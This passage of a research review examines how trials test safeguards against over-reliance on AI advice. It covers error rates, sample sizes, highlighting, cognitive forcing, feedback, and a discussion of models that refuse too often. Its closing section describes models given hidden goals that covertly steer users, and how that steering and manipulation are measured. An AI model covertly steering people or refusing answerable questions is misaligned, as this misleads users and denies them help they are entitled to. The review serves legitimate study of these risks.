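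The safeguards mostly made people more cautious about all advice, without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found the same trade-off in three preregistered experiments on second opinions. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's recommendation, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose. When people could choose whether and when to ask a peer, over-reliance sometimes fell without under-reliance rising. Researchers therefore have to choose how to deliver a safeguard as well as which one to test.

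### What each comparison group is for

A complete trial has an arm without a model, an arm with the model and no safeguard, and an arm for the model with each safeguard. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone, 55% with the model, and 58% with the model and a warning. If researchers leave out the arm without a model, they see the warning raise accuracy from 55% to 58% but miss that people do better alone. If they leave out the arm with the model and no safeguard, the warning seems to do harm, although it recovers three of the five percentage points lost with the model.

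The trial by Bo and colleagues had no arm without a model. Participants' first answers provide a partial baseline, but their second answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the advice. The trial can therefore compare the safeguards with plain advice, but it gives weaker evidence on whether the advice helped.

An arm without a model also helps to distinguish over-reliance from errors people would make anyway because the questions are hard. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's label for each case were wrong on 66.0% of the questions the AI got wrong, and online volunteers were wrong on 75.5%. A control group without the AI made the same errors significantly less often, so the wrong labels were at least partly responsible.

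Comparing assisted participants with people working alone can also make the problem look smaller. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that participants with one form of assistance adopted 61.0% of the AI's wrong suggestions on a set of difficult questions. Yet on the questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy was no lower than that of people working alone. Many of the wrong suggestions they adopted may have replaced mistakes they would have made anyway.

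### Tasks that people can attempt but not look up

Bo and colleagues wanted tasks that an ordinary person could reason about, that took real effort, and that were hard to cheat on. They reworded a question so that a search engine would not find the answer, and they photographed their own jars of beans, with many of the beans hidden. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*) blocked pasting in an experiment where participants wrote prompts for a diagram-drawing tool. None of these measures would stop someone from consulting another chatbot on their phone.

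These requirements limit what a trial can show. Bo and colleagues excluded questions of fact, because people either know the answer or don't. But people often ask chatbots about facts, and an invented fact may be harder to catch than a flaw in an argument.

The task can also be too hard. On the LSAT task, participants working alone got 36.0% of the questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. People who can barely solve a problem have little basis for judging advice about it, so a safeguard that asks them to think harder may fail on this task but work on easier questions. A pilot study can find questions that people working alone usually, but not always, get right.

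### How often should the advice be wrong?

Researchers usually control how often participants see bad advice by using seeded errors, which are wrong answers placed in the advice to see whether people catch them. Bo and colleagues made good and bad advice equally common. This measures both over-reliance and under-reliance efficiently, but few people would keep using a model that was wrong half the time.

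The choice of error rate can change which safeguard looks best. The next table applies the LSAT acceptance rates from Bo's trial to two possible mixes of good and bad advice, and gives the share of disagreements in which people would respond correctly.

| | Advice good in 50% of disagreements | Advice good in 90% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 55.0% | 63.8% |
| Disclaimer | 63.5% | 69.5% |
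| Highlighting | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Implicit answer | 60.5% | 58.5% |

With the first mix, all three safeguards are better than plain advice. With the second, highlighting and the implicit answer are both worse than plain advice. Highlighting is better only when the advice is good in less than about 56% of disagreements, and the implicit answer is better only when the advice is good in less than about 70%. These percentages come from small samples, so they are more useful for illustrating the problem than for ranking the safeguards.

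In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this procedure by combining recorded answers from ten earlier datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions, and compared it with showing people the AI's advice directly.

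The procedure was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than direct advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the procedure was 4.45 points more accurate overall. But the two methods would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 53% of the time, so a trial that deliberately made half of the AI's answers wrong would have slightly favoured direct advice.

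Both calculations assume that people respond to advice the same way however often the model fails. An experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. They had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five.

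Rare errors may also be harder to notice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that very accurate software increases automation bias, the tendency to rely on software instead of checking for oneself, so clinicians are less able to detect its occasional failures. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people doing visual searches missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Participants in a trial where the model often errs may therefore seem more vigilant than they would be with a model that is rarely wrong.

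Seeded errors can act as a safeguard. *Check the box!* describes earlier research in which people who encountered system errors during training checked the system more carefully afterwards. If seeded errors teach participants in the control arm to check, a safeguard that encourages checking will seem to add little.

The simplest remedy is to give the AI advice the same error rate as the model people would actually use. Some trials use more plausible error rates than Bo's. The AI advice in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) was right 71% of the time in one version and 64% in another. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the advice was right 85% of the time, and the researchers told participants this rate. Whether to disclose the rate is also a design choice, because people outside the laboratory rarely know it.

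A trial with a realistic error rate needs many answers. If 5% of the advice is wrong, researchers need 25,000 answers to observe 1,250 responses to bad advice. One compromise is to assign some participants to a high error rate and others to a realistic one. The first group gives precise estimates of how people handle bad advice, and the second shows whether the safeguards rank the same at a realistic error rate.

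### One answer or two

Bo and colleagues chose two-stage answering partly to engage participants. They argue that participants who see the question and the advice together have little reason to think, which can inflate over-reliance.

But having participants answer before they see the AI's advice is itself a form of cognitive forcing. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites research showing that people follow wrong AI advice less once they have made their own decision. Two-stage answering gives this protection to every arm of a trial, including the control. A safeguard that works by making people think first may then appear useless, even though it would help users who go straight to the chatbot.

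The procedure should therefore resemble the situation the researchers care about. Two-stage answering suits a study of doctors who form an opinion before opening the software, and one-stage answering suits a study of people who type in a question and read the reply. If both situations matter, researchers can randomly assign half of the participants in each arm to each procedure. In the one-stage half, they can use the arm without a model to estimate how people would have answered alone, but only on average, not for each person.

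### Paying for good decisions

Participants lose nothing by being wrong, so researchers often pay for accuracy. Bo and colleagues paid $1.28 for taking part, plus up to 26 cents for correct LSAT answers and for estimates within 10% of the true count. The average bonus was seven cents, which is a weak substitute for real stakes. They paid for accuracy both before and after participants saw the advice, and acknowledge that this may have encouraged hedging. An unsure participant can improve their chance of earning something by giving a different answer each time, and the change then looks like an effect of the advice.

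*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out that the usual bonus rewards a correct final answer whether the person worked it out or copied it. If the AI is more accurate than the participant, copying every answer earns the most money for the least effort. Some of the over-reliance in such a trial may therefore be a sensible response to the payment scheme, and a safeguard that makes people think would require more effort for no extra pay.

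Anthis and colleagues used payment to measure reliance directly. After each participant bid for the use of the tool, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the random price and used the tool. The bid affected whether participants bought, not how much they paid, so their best strategy was to bid what using the tool was worth to them. For example, if success earned 50 cents, someone who was indifferent to risk and expected to succeed 60% of the time should bid 30 cents. This method can measure reliance on tools that produce drawings or text, where people have no first answer of their own to keep.

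### Why researchers should usually randomize people

Researchers could randomize individual questions, so that each participant sees a safeguard on some but not others. This needs fewer people because each person serves as their own control, but it fails if a safeguard on one question changes behaviour on the next.

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested what they call a friction, a deliberate obstacle that makes people think before they use a model. They randomly assigned 47 people to a baseline arm and 53 to a friction arm. Everyone took a short quiz on US foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, then answered ten more questions on each topic. For each of these later questions, participants could click a button to see the model's answer.

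People in the friction arm who had outscored the model on that topic in the quiz had to click a second button, which showed how many questions out of ten they and the model could be expected to get right. In mathematics, 49 of the 53 people saw this reminder, compared with 42 in foreign policy, 12 in computer science and none in biology, where the model was right about 90% of the time.

People in the friction arm asked for the model's answer significantly less often on all four topics. Collins and colleagues suggest that a reminder of the model's weakness in mathematics made people doubt it on other topics, or gave them more confidence in themselves. Participants' estimates fit both explanations. In biology, those in the friction arm expected the model to get 55% right, compared with 60% in the baseline arm, and expected to get 48% right themselves, compared with 40%. These differences are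 small relative to their margins of error.

Suppose people using an ordinary interface ask for the model's answer on 60% of questions. A trial adds a friction to half of each person's questions. People ask on 30% of those questions and, because the friction has made them warier, on 45% of the rest. Comparing the two sets suggests that the friction reduces requests by 15 percentage points, but it actually reduces them by 30 points on the questions that have it and by 15 points on the others. Comparing these people with a separate arm that never sees the friction reveals both effects.

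Within Collins's friction arm, people who saw the second button asked for help less than those who didn't. But these two groups weren't randomly assigned, and the people who saw the button had also done better in the quiz, so the button may not explain the difference. Accuracy was about the same in the two arms, at 67% in biology for both. The researchers didn't collect first answers, so they couldn't tell which of the people who skipped the model would have benefited from it.

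Researchers can still vary some things for the same participant. Each participant can see both good and bad advice, for example, as long as the interface stays the same throughout. If participants are likely to discuss the study with each other, as pupils in a classroom would, researchers should randomize whole classes instead of individual pupils.

### A main outcome, and the costs to the user

A trial that compares several safeguards across several tasks and measures is more likely to find an apparent effect by chance. Bo and colleagues compared three safeguards with the control on three measures, once for the LSAT task and at three cut-offs for the jar task, which makes 36 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of these would be significant on average even if no safeguard had any effect. They found eight, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

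The disclaimer's success is more doubtful. Its improvement in the LSAT ratio had a p-value of 0.04, meaning that if the disclaimer had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. Correcting for only the three safeguards tested on that ratio would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017. Bo and colleagues disclose that they preregistered their analysis without a correction. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a separate randomized trial in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

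Preregistering one main outcome reduces this problem. The most useful outcome is usually the quality of people's final decisions when the model makes errors at a realistic rate, because the safeguard is meant to improve those decisions. The rates of over-reliance and under-reliance can then help explain the result.

Researchers should also measure the burden a safeguard places on its users. Bo and colleagues divided the time people spent on each question after seeing the advice by the time they spent before seeing it. The disclaimer changed this ratio little, but the implicit answer nearly doubled it on the jar questions. Participants rated the advice as less helpful with each safeguard than without one. With highlighting, they also found the advice less accurate and gained less confidence from it.

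Researchers can weigh time against accuracy by calculating the time users spend per error prevented. If a safeguard adds 30 seconds to each question and prevents two errors in every hundred questions, users spend 25 minutes per error prevented. That is worthwhile for a drug dose but not for a trivia question. The burden is different in the procedure that Berger and colleagues studied, which requires a second person to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

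A safeguard that annoys people can lose all its benefit outside a trial, because ordinary users can turn it off or switch to another chatbot. Paid volunteers put up with it because they want to finish the study. Researchers can get some idea of this effect by letting participants turn the safeguard off in a final round, then analyzing the results of everyone assigned to it, including those who turned it off.

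### How many participants?

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To compare two arms with shares correct of *p*₁ and *p*₂, they need roughly this many independent answers in each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose a safeguard raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 75%. The bracket is then 0.21 + 0.1875 = 0.3975 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so *n* is about 1,250 answers per arm. Halving the effect to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple *n*.

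Testing four safeguards against the control gives four chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk equally among the tests, leaving 1.25% for each. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.50 and the required sample size to about 1,770 answers per arm.

One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so a trial that collects several answers from each person needs more answers than if they were all independent. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of all variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. If each person gives *m* answers and the correlation is *ρ*, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many answers. With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so a trial that would need 1,250 independent answers per arm needs 3,500, from about 350 people.

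| Questions per person | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 750 |
| 10 | 350 |
| 20 | 300 |

Asking each participant ten questions instead of one greatly reduces the number of participants needed, but going from ten to twenty reduces it by only 50 per arm. However many questions each person answers, every arm still needs at least about 250 people. With ten questions per person and the Bonferroni correction, a trial of four safeguards needs about 500 people per arm, or 3,000 in total if it also includes a plain-model arm and an arm without a model.

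By this standard, Bo's trial was small. With about 100 people per arm and two LSAT questions each, it could reliably detect only differences in final accuracy of about 15 points or more. Finding no significant difference between the arms is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards had no effect on accuracy. The sample for under-reliance was even smaller, since only about 60 answers in each arm came from people who started out wrong and then received correct advice. With so few answers, even the 14-point drop in acceptance of good advice with highlighting could be due to chance, or it could be a serious drawback of that safeguard.

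When errors are rare, over-reliance is just as hard to measure precisely. If one piece of advice in ten is wrong, a ten-question session gives each participant one chance to catch an error. Detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 70% to 75% then takes at least 1,250 people per arm, as in the first row of the table.

For more complicated designs, researchers can simulate the trial thousands of times and count how often the analysis finds the effect they put in. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models over five daily sessions, used 5,000 simulations to choose a sample size of 380 people per arm. The researchers wanted at least 90% power to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the smallest they would care about.

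A trial needs enough questions, however many people take part. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants' accuracy varied more between questions (variance 3.46 on the statistical model's scale) than between people (1.04). One unusually hard question probably caused much of the variation between questions. Bo's trial used two LSAT questions and two jars, so a single odd question could have produced the difference between the tasks. If researchers gave each participant a random selection from a larger pool of questions, they could tell whether a disclaimer helps with logic problems in general or only with the two in that trial.

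## Which safeguards have improved decisions within a single session?

Marking the figures that a model is unsure of has helped people catch its errors, and so has paying people for accuracy while telling them after each answer whether they were right. Neither safeguard clearly led people to use fewer of the model's correct answers. Both results come from narrow tasks in which researchers controlled when the model was wrong. The evidence for other safeguards is weaker, either because people followed less of the model's good advice as well as less of its bad advice, or because researchers didn't measure decisions made with a model's help.

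### Making people think first

Research on cognitive forcing with AI advice largely goes back to *To Trust or to Think*, by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021). They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by swapping an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI. They tested three kinds of forcing, in which participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to request it. People in these conditions followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

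Participants gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was larger for people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking.

With language models, forcing has reduced people's reliance without clearly improving their decisions. In Bo's study, the implicit answer made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice on the jar questions. In Collins's study, friction reduced requests for help but left accuracy about the same.

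Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can't attribute poor decisions to bias unless participants had the information a rational person would need to find the best decision. This concern applies to all these results. Someone who doesn't know how often an AI errs can't work out how far to trust it. If a delay makes that person follow wrong advice less often, it may have improved their thinking or only led them to suspect that the AI is unreliable.

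Chatbot users don't know the error rate either, so a trial that withholds it can still test whether a delay would improve their decisions. Random assignment makes the comparison fair whatever participants are thinking. But the result applies only to error rates close to the one in the trial, and it may not show why the delay works. To find out, researchers could tell half the participants in each arm how accurate the AI is. If the delay helps only those who aren't told, it is probably working as a hint.

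### Marking doubtful figures

A delay slows people down on every answer, including the correct ones. Highlighting is supposed to direct their attention to the answers that need it.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first had 90 Americans choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. Each choice had a right answer, the SUV with more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants searched with a tool built on GPT-3.5, and the others used an ordinary search engine. The first four comparisons were easy for the model. The fifth included a Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to confuse the car's cargo space with the seats up with its cargo space with the seats down.

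| | Model-based search | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per comparison | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Right choice, four easy comparisons | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Right choice, misleading comparison | 47% | 93% |

Chance could explain the difference on the easy comparisons but not the one on the misleading comparison. Of the 51 people with the model, 30 sent a single query for the misleading comparison, and 23 of those 30 got a wrong figure and chose the wrong vehicle. Most of the 23 had pasted in the question unchanged, while the seven who got the right figure had tended to reword it. Nobody who received a wrong figure tried to check it with another query. Participants in the two arms rated their results equally reliable.

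How bad this is depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose it misleads people on one comparison in ten, and the small difference on easy comparisons is due to chance. Over 100 comparisons, people using the model would save about three hours and make four or five more wrong choices. That may be a reasonable trade when choosing a restaurant, but it is less reasonable when choosing a van.

The second experiment tested highlighting on 120 people, all of whom used a model-based tool. One group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less when generating them. A second group also saw the more probable measurements in green, and a control group saw no highlighting. On the misleading comparison, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the red-only group and 58% of the group that saw both colours. Accuracy on the two easy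 comparisons was high in all three groups.

The researchers used an older model, GPT-3, because it gave them access to word probabilities. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the misleading comparison. This made the test favourable, because the colours were mostly accurate and participants who asked again could get the right figure. The experiment is good evidence that people will act on an accurate warning, but it does not show whether a model can produce one.

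Even an accurate warning often failed. In the two highlighted arms, 31 people began the misleading comparison by asking the model directly to compare the vehicles, and they made only 15 meaningful follow-up queries. That was still a much higher rate than in the control arm, where 19 people began the same way and two followed up.

Warnings are likely to be less accurate in ordinary use. A word's probability reflects how predictable it is, which is only loosely related to whether the sentence is true. Bo's highlighting, which also used word probabilities, may have kept people from using some good advice. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an earlier study of programming tools in which highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code to which the model assigned low probability. This suggests that designers should base the colours on the errors people need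 to fix, which requires data on those errors.

### A model that asks questions instead of answering

Highlighting leaves the model's answer on the screen. A designer can go further and have the model withhold the answer, asking questions that help users reach their own. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organization that applies behavioural science to policy, tested this idea on a large scale. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) analyses responses from 3,793 adults in the UK and US, randomly assigned to four arms:

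- **No model:** participants answered alone.
- **Optional model:** they could chat with Gemini 2.5 Flash about each question if they wished.
- **Required model:** they had to send it at least one message before answering.
- **Reflective model:** they also had to send a message, but the model had instructions to ask questions and not to give answers.

Several of the questions had no answer key, so BIT measured bias by giving people different versions of the same scenario. In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that the library was offering a better room for free. Half had already paid $300, and half had paid a $30 deposit. The library was the better choice in both versions, so if people who had paid $300 were more likely to stay with the hotel, BIT counted the difference as sunk-cost bias.

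Another scenario tested outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result. A taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes to the airport, and the passenger either caught the flight or missed it because of bad luck. Participants then chose a route for the next trip. A third scenario offered magazine subscriptions, and half the participants also saw a decoy, a poor option that makes an expensive one look like a bargain. The table shows the size of each bias in percentage points, which BIT adjusted for age, income and other traits.

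| | No model | Optional model | Required model | Reflective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Requiring people to use the model roughly halved sunk-cost bias, cut outcome bias by two-thirds and nearly eliminated an anchoring effect. Among people without a model, the median guess at daily births in the US was about 24,000 higher for those who saw an irrelevant high number than for those who saw a low one. Among people required to use the model, the difference was about 2,000. But requiring the model tripled the effect of the decoy. In BIT's own tests, the model could identify the decoy correctly and then recommend the option the decoy was meant to promote.

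The reflective model did not significantly reduce any of the four biases. Because asking questions weakened its influence, it helped less than the required model where the required model's advice was good, and did less harm where that advice was bad. One would expect this pattern if people in the required-model arm mostly followed the model's suggestions.

The reflective model may still have had a modest benefit, because BIT's comparison of the reflective and control arms could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more in the three biases in the table, judging by the margins of error. The reflective model made people's answers to two versions of a moral dilemma more alike. BIT suggests that the model led them to notice what the versions had in common, but more consistent answers to a moral question aren't necessarily better.

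The bigger problem is that more people quit in the arms with a model. In the control arm, 94% of participants finished, compared with 83% with the optional model, 70% with the required model and 65% with the reflective model. Those who left differed from those who stayed in age, income and employment. The model could take up to ten seconds to reply, and if impatient people are both more biased and more likely to quit, the arms that lose more of them will look less biased than they should. BIT calculated that if the missing people had given the most extreme answers possible, some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse.

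### Three minutes of training

People could also prepare before they open a chatbot, which wouldn't require changing the model. *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) gave 76 Americans a three-minute lesson on thinking for themselves before relying on AI and checking important information against independent sources. Another 75 had an equally long lesson on passwords, backups and other conventional security topics. The first group then scored 65.3% on an 18-question quiz and the second group scored 57.4% on the same quiz, a difference of 7.9 points, or about 1.4 questions (p = 0.0017).

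The matched lesson makes this a fairer comparison than most tests of training, in which the control group often gets nothing. The quiz asked people to judge news items, compare claims with their sources, and decide what to do about suspicious emails. But nobody used a language model, so the trial gives no direct evidence about over-reliance.

The quiz also overlapped with the lesson. One question described an email in which a chief executive asked for Amazon gift cards, and the best answer was to check in person or through official channels. Among trained participants, 80.3% chose that answer, compared with 65.3% of the control group. Minutes earlier, the lesson had told the trained participants to confirm urgent requests through a different channel. They may have remembered the instruction without getting better at noticing when they need it.

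The largest gain Aydin reports is in ethical responsibility, where scores rose from 36% to 52%, a relative improvement of 44% (p = 0.046). That part of the quiz had few questions. Of the five areas tested, only integrity, which covered checking claims against sources, improved by enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, with scores rising from 43.4% to 54.4%.

Aydin recommends that chatbots display "Think First, Verify Always" in place of their usual warnings. The trial didn't test this, and people may not read a slogan under a chat window. A more informative trial would teach people the lesson behind the slogan and then have them answer questions with a model that is sometimes wrong. It would also measure how much of the model's good advice they reject, since a lesson that makes people suspicious could easily lower their accuracy.

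### Payment and feedback

People in these studies may be able to judge a model's answers well but have no reason to bother. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested this as part of three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Participants solved seven puzzles that each suggest a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale.

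In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone.

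Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They add that surrender isn't inherently irrational, because deferring to a system that is more accurate than oneself can be the best policy. The chatbot in their study was right about half the time, so people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, slightly more than people working alone. Copying it every time would have produced about 50%, so deferring did not hurt the scores of people who couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

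Calling this "surrender" also assumes that people stopped thinking, which Shaw and Nave didn't observe. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of cases across the three experiments, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. But some of these people may have worked through the chatbot's rationale and mistakenly found it convincing.

The third experiment tested the safeguard, a combination of payment and feedback, by randomly assigning 450 people either to receive it or to work under ordinary conditions. Those who received it earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone also worked on one puzzle without the chatbot.

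| Share of puzzles answered correctly | Ordinary conditions | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback together are among the few safeguards that have led people both to reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers and to accept more of its right ones. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with payment and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% under ordinary conditions, and accepted 92.2% of its right answers, compared with 87.6%.

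However, the table shows that accuracy rose most on the puzzle without the chatbot, so much of the gain must have come from people trying harder or learning how such puzzles work. The gap between puzzles with right and wrong advice hardly changed, from 38 points to 35. The higher rejection rate suggests that people also became more selective about the advice, but that rate covers only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, so the two groups compared may differ despite random assignment.

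Since payment and feedback always came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback may account for most of the combined effect, because it showed people that the obvious answer was usually wrong. The chatbot's errors were these same obvious answers, so people who learned to avoid them would also learn to reject the chatbot's errors. This would be harder to learn with a model whose errors are less predictable.

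Paying for accuracy also gives people who take a study at home a reason to look up the answers. Spatharioti and colleagues mention this risk in explaining why they didn't offer such payment. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside help, but this instruction is hard to enforce.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered participants' accuracy with the chatbot from 51.9% to 38.9%. A safeguard that works for volunteers with time to spare may not work for people who must decide quickly, such as a nurse at the end of a shift.

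People with a high need for cognition did better when the chatbot was wrong, and they also benefited most from Buçinca's forcing designs. A delay may therefore help least for the people who over-rely most, and researchers who report only an average effect would miss this.

### Shorter answers and refusals

Developers can change what a model writes more easily than they can motivate its users. One simple option is to change the length of its answers. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an analysis and conclusion from GPT-5. The researchers planted errors in seven of the conclusions and left the reasoning intact. Participants judged whether each response was correct. The table gives the estimated share of correct judgments, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

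| | Short responses | Medium responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Model right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Medium-length responses look best in both rows, as the researchers had predicted. But each question came with only one response, so the effects of length and difficulty can't be separated. With only seven wrong responses spread over three lengths, one or two obvious errors could have produced the whole advantage. The analysis allows for differences between questions but not between people, which may make the intervals too narrow. The "long" responses had at most 150 words, and many chatbot answers are longer.

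The low scores in the top row are more informative than the differences between lengths. Participants missed about half of the errors or more at every length, even though they knew they were looking for errors and each planted conclusion contradicted the reasoning above it.

A model can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people evaluate a series of 18 exchanges with an AI that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. In some conditions, the AI gave a reason for refusing, such as a lack of relevant information. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

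Participants rated the answers of an AI that sometimes refused to answer as no more accurate than those of an AI that always answered. This matters for companies that use customer ratings to improve their models, because customers would rate a confident false answer higher than an honest refusal.

Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction and perceived accuracy, and neither of these is decision quality. Shaw and Nave's first experiment allows a rough estimate of what refusals would do to decisions. If a refusal leaves people to solve the puzzle alone, withholding a wrong answer raises their accuracy by 14.3 points, and withholding a right one lowers it by 25.2. If *q* is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong, refusing helps when

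14.3 × *q* > 25.2 × (1 − *q*)

This gives a *q* of about 64%, so a model should refuse only when its answer is considerably more likely to be wrong than right, at least for puzzles like these and if both kinds of error matter equally. Some models refuse far too readily by this standard. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

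### Wrong advice caught, right advice lost, time spent

The table compares the studies on these three points. It omits the training and refusal studies because neither recorded how people used a model's advice to decide.

| Safeguard | Wrong advice caught | Right advice lost | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | More than with explanations alone, in Buçinca's experiment | More on Bo's jar questions | Extra time on every answer |
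| Red highlighting | Right choices on the misleading comparison rose from 26% to 53% | No clear loss on easy comparisons | 3.0 queries instead of 2.2 on the misleading comparison |
| Reflective model | Smaller decoy effect than with the required model | Most of the required model's benefit | Median survey time of 9 min 48 s, compared with 5 min 59 s without a model |
| Payment and feedback | Rejections of wrong advice rose from 20% to 42% | None: rejections of right advice fell from 12% to 8% | Not a main outcome |
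| Medium-length responses | 54% of errors, compared with 25% for short responses and 31% for long ones | No sign of a loss | Not a main outcome |

The gains from highlighting (27 points) and from payment and feedback (22 points) aren't directly comparable because they measure different outcomes. Highlighting increased right decisions about one pair of vehicles, where a second query could supply the correct figure. Payment and feedback increased how often people rejected wrong advice on puzzles, but they then had to solve the puzzles themselves and could still get them wrong.

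The models also differed, from GPT-3 in the highlighting experiment to GPT-5 in the study of length. A newer model may make fewer errors and give more convincing arguments for them. Error rates differed too. The highlighted tool was misleading in one comparison out of three, Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half the puzzles, and the model in BIT made whatever errors it normally would. No trial has tested all these safeguards on the same questions with the same model, so any ranking of them would partly reflect these differences.

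Forcing can lead people to reject correct advice, so it improves decisions overall only if the model is wrong often enough. That is a reason to prefer highlighting or feedback, which improved how people handled both correct and incorrect advice, if those results hold up on other tasks.

Both of those safeguards gave people good information about particular answers because the researchers knew the correct ones. Spatharioti and colleagues fed the correct measurements to their model, and Shaw and Nave had an answer key. A company whose chatbot answers millions of new questions has neither, so it would need another way to tell which answers to flag.

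## How is protection against a misleading model tested?

A model can give bad advice by mistake, or because someone has instructed it to steer its users. A shop could have its assistant favour the products that earn the shop the most, and a political campaign could run a chatbot that only seems neutral. To study this kind of steering, researchers give a model a hidden goal and measure how far people move towards it.

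### What a hidden goal changes

Accuracy is a poor guide to such a model because its errors aren't random. Suppose a shopping assistant answers 100 questions and is wrong only on the five that decide which product someone buys. It is right 95% of the time, and a user who checks ten answers at random has a 58% chance of finding no errors. The 95 correct answers also give the user a reason to trust the five wrong ones.

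Researchers therefore score movement towards the goal. As with other decisions that have no answer key, they can randomly choose which of two options the model promotes to each person. They then calculate

Steering effect = share choosing A when the model promotes A − share choosing A when it promotes B

If 70% of people pick a risky fund when the model promotes it, and 40% pick it when the model promotes a safe one, the steering effect is 30 percentage points.

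### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from other persuasion by how it works. Rational persuasion is open about its aim and offers facts and reasons that people can consider and reject. Manipulation bypasses people's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this definition, manipulation wrongs people even if it fails to change their minds, and successful manipulation does not necessarily lead them to a worse decision.

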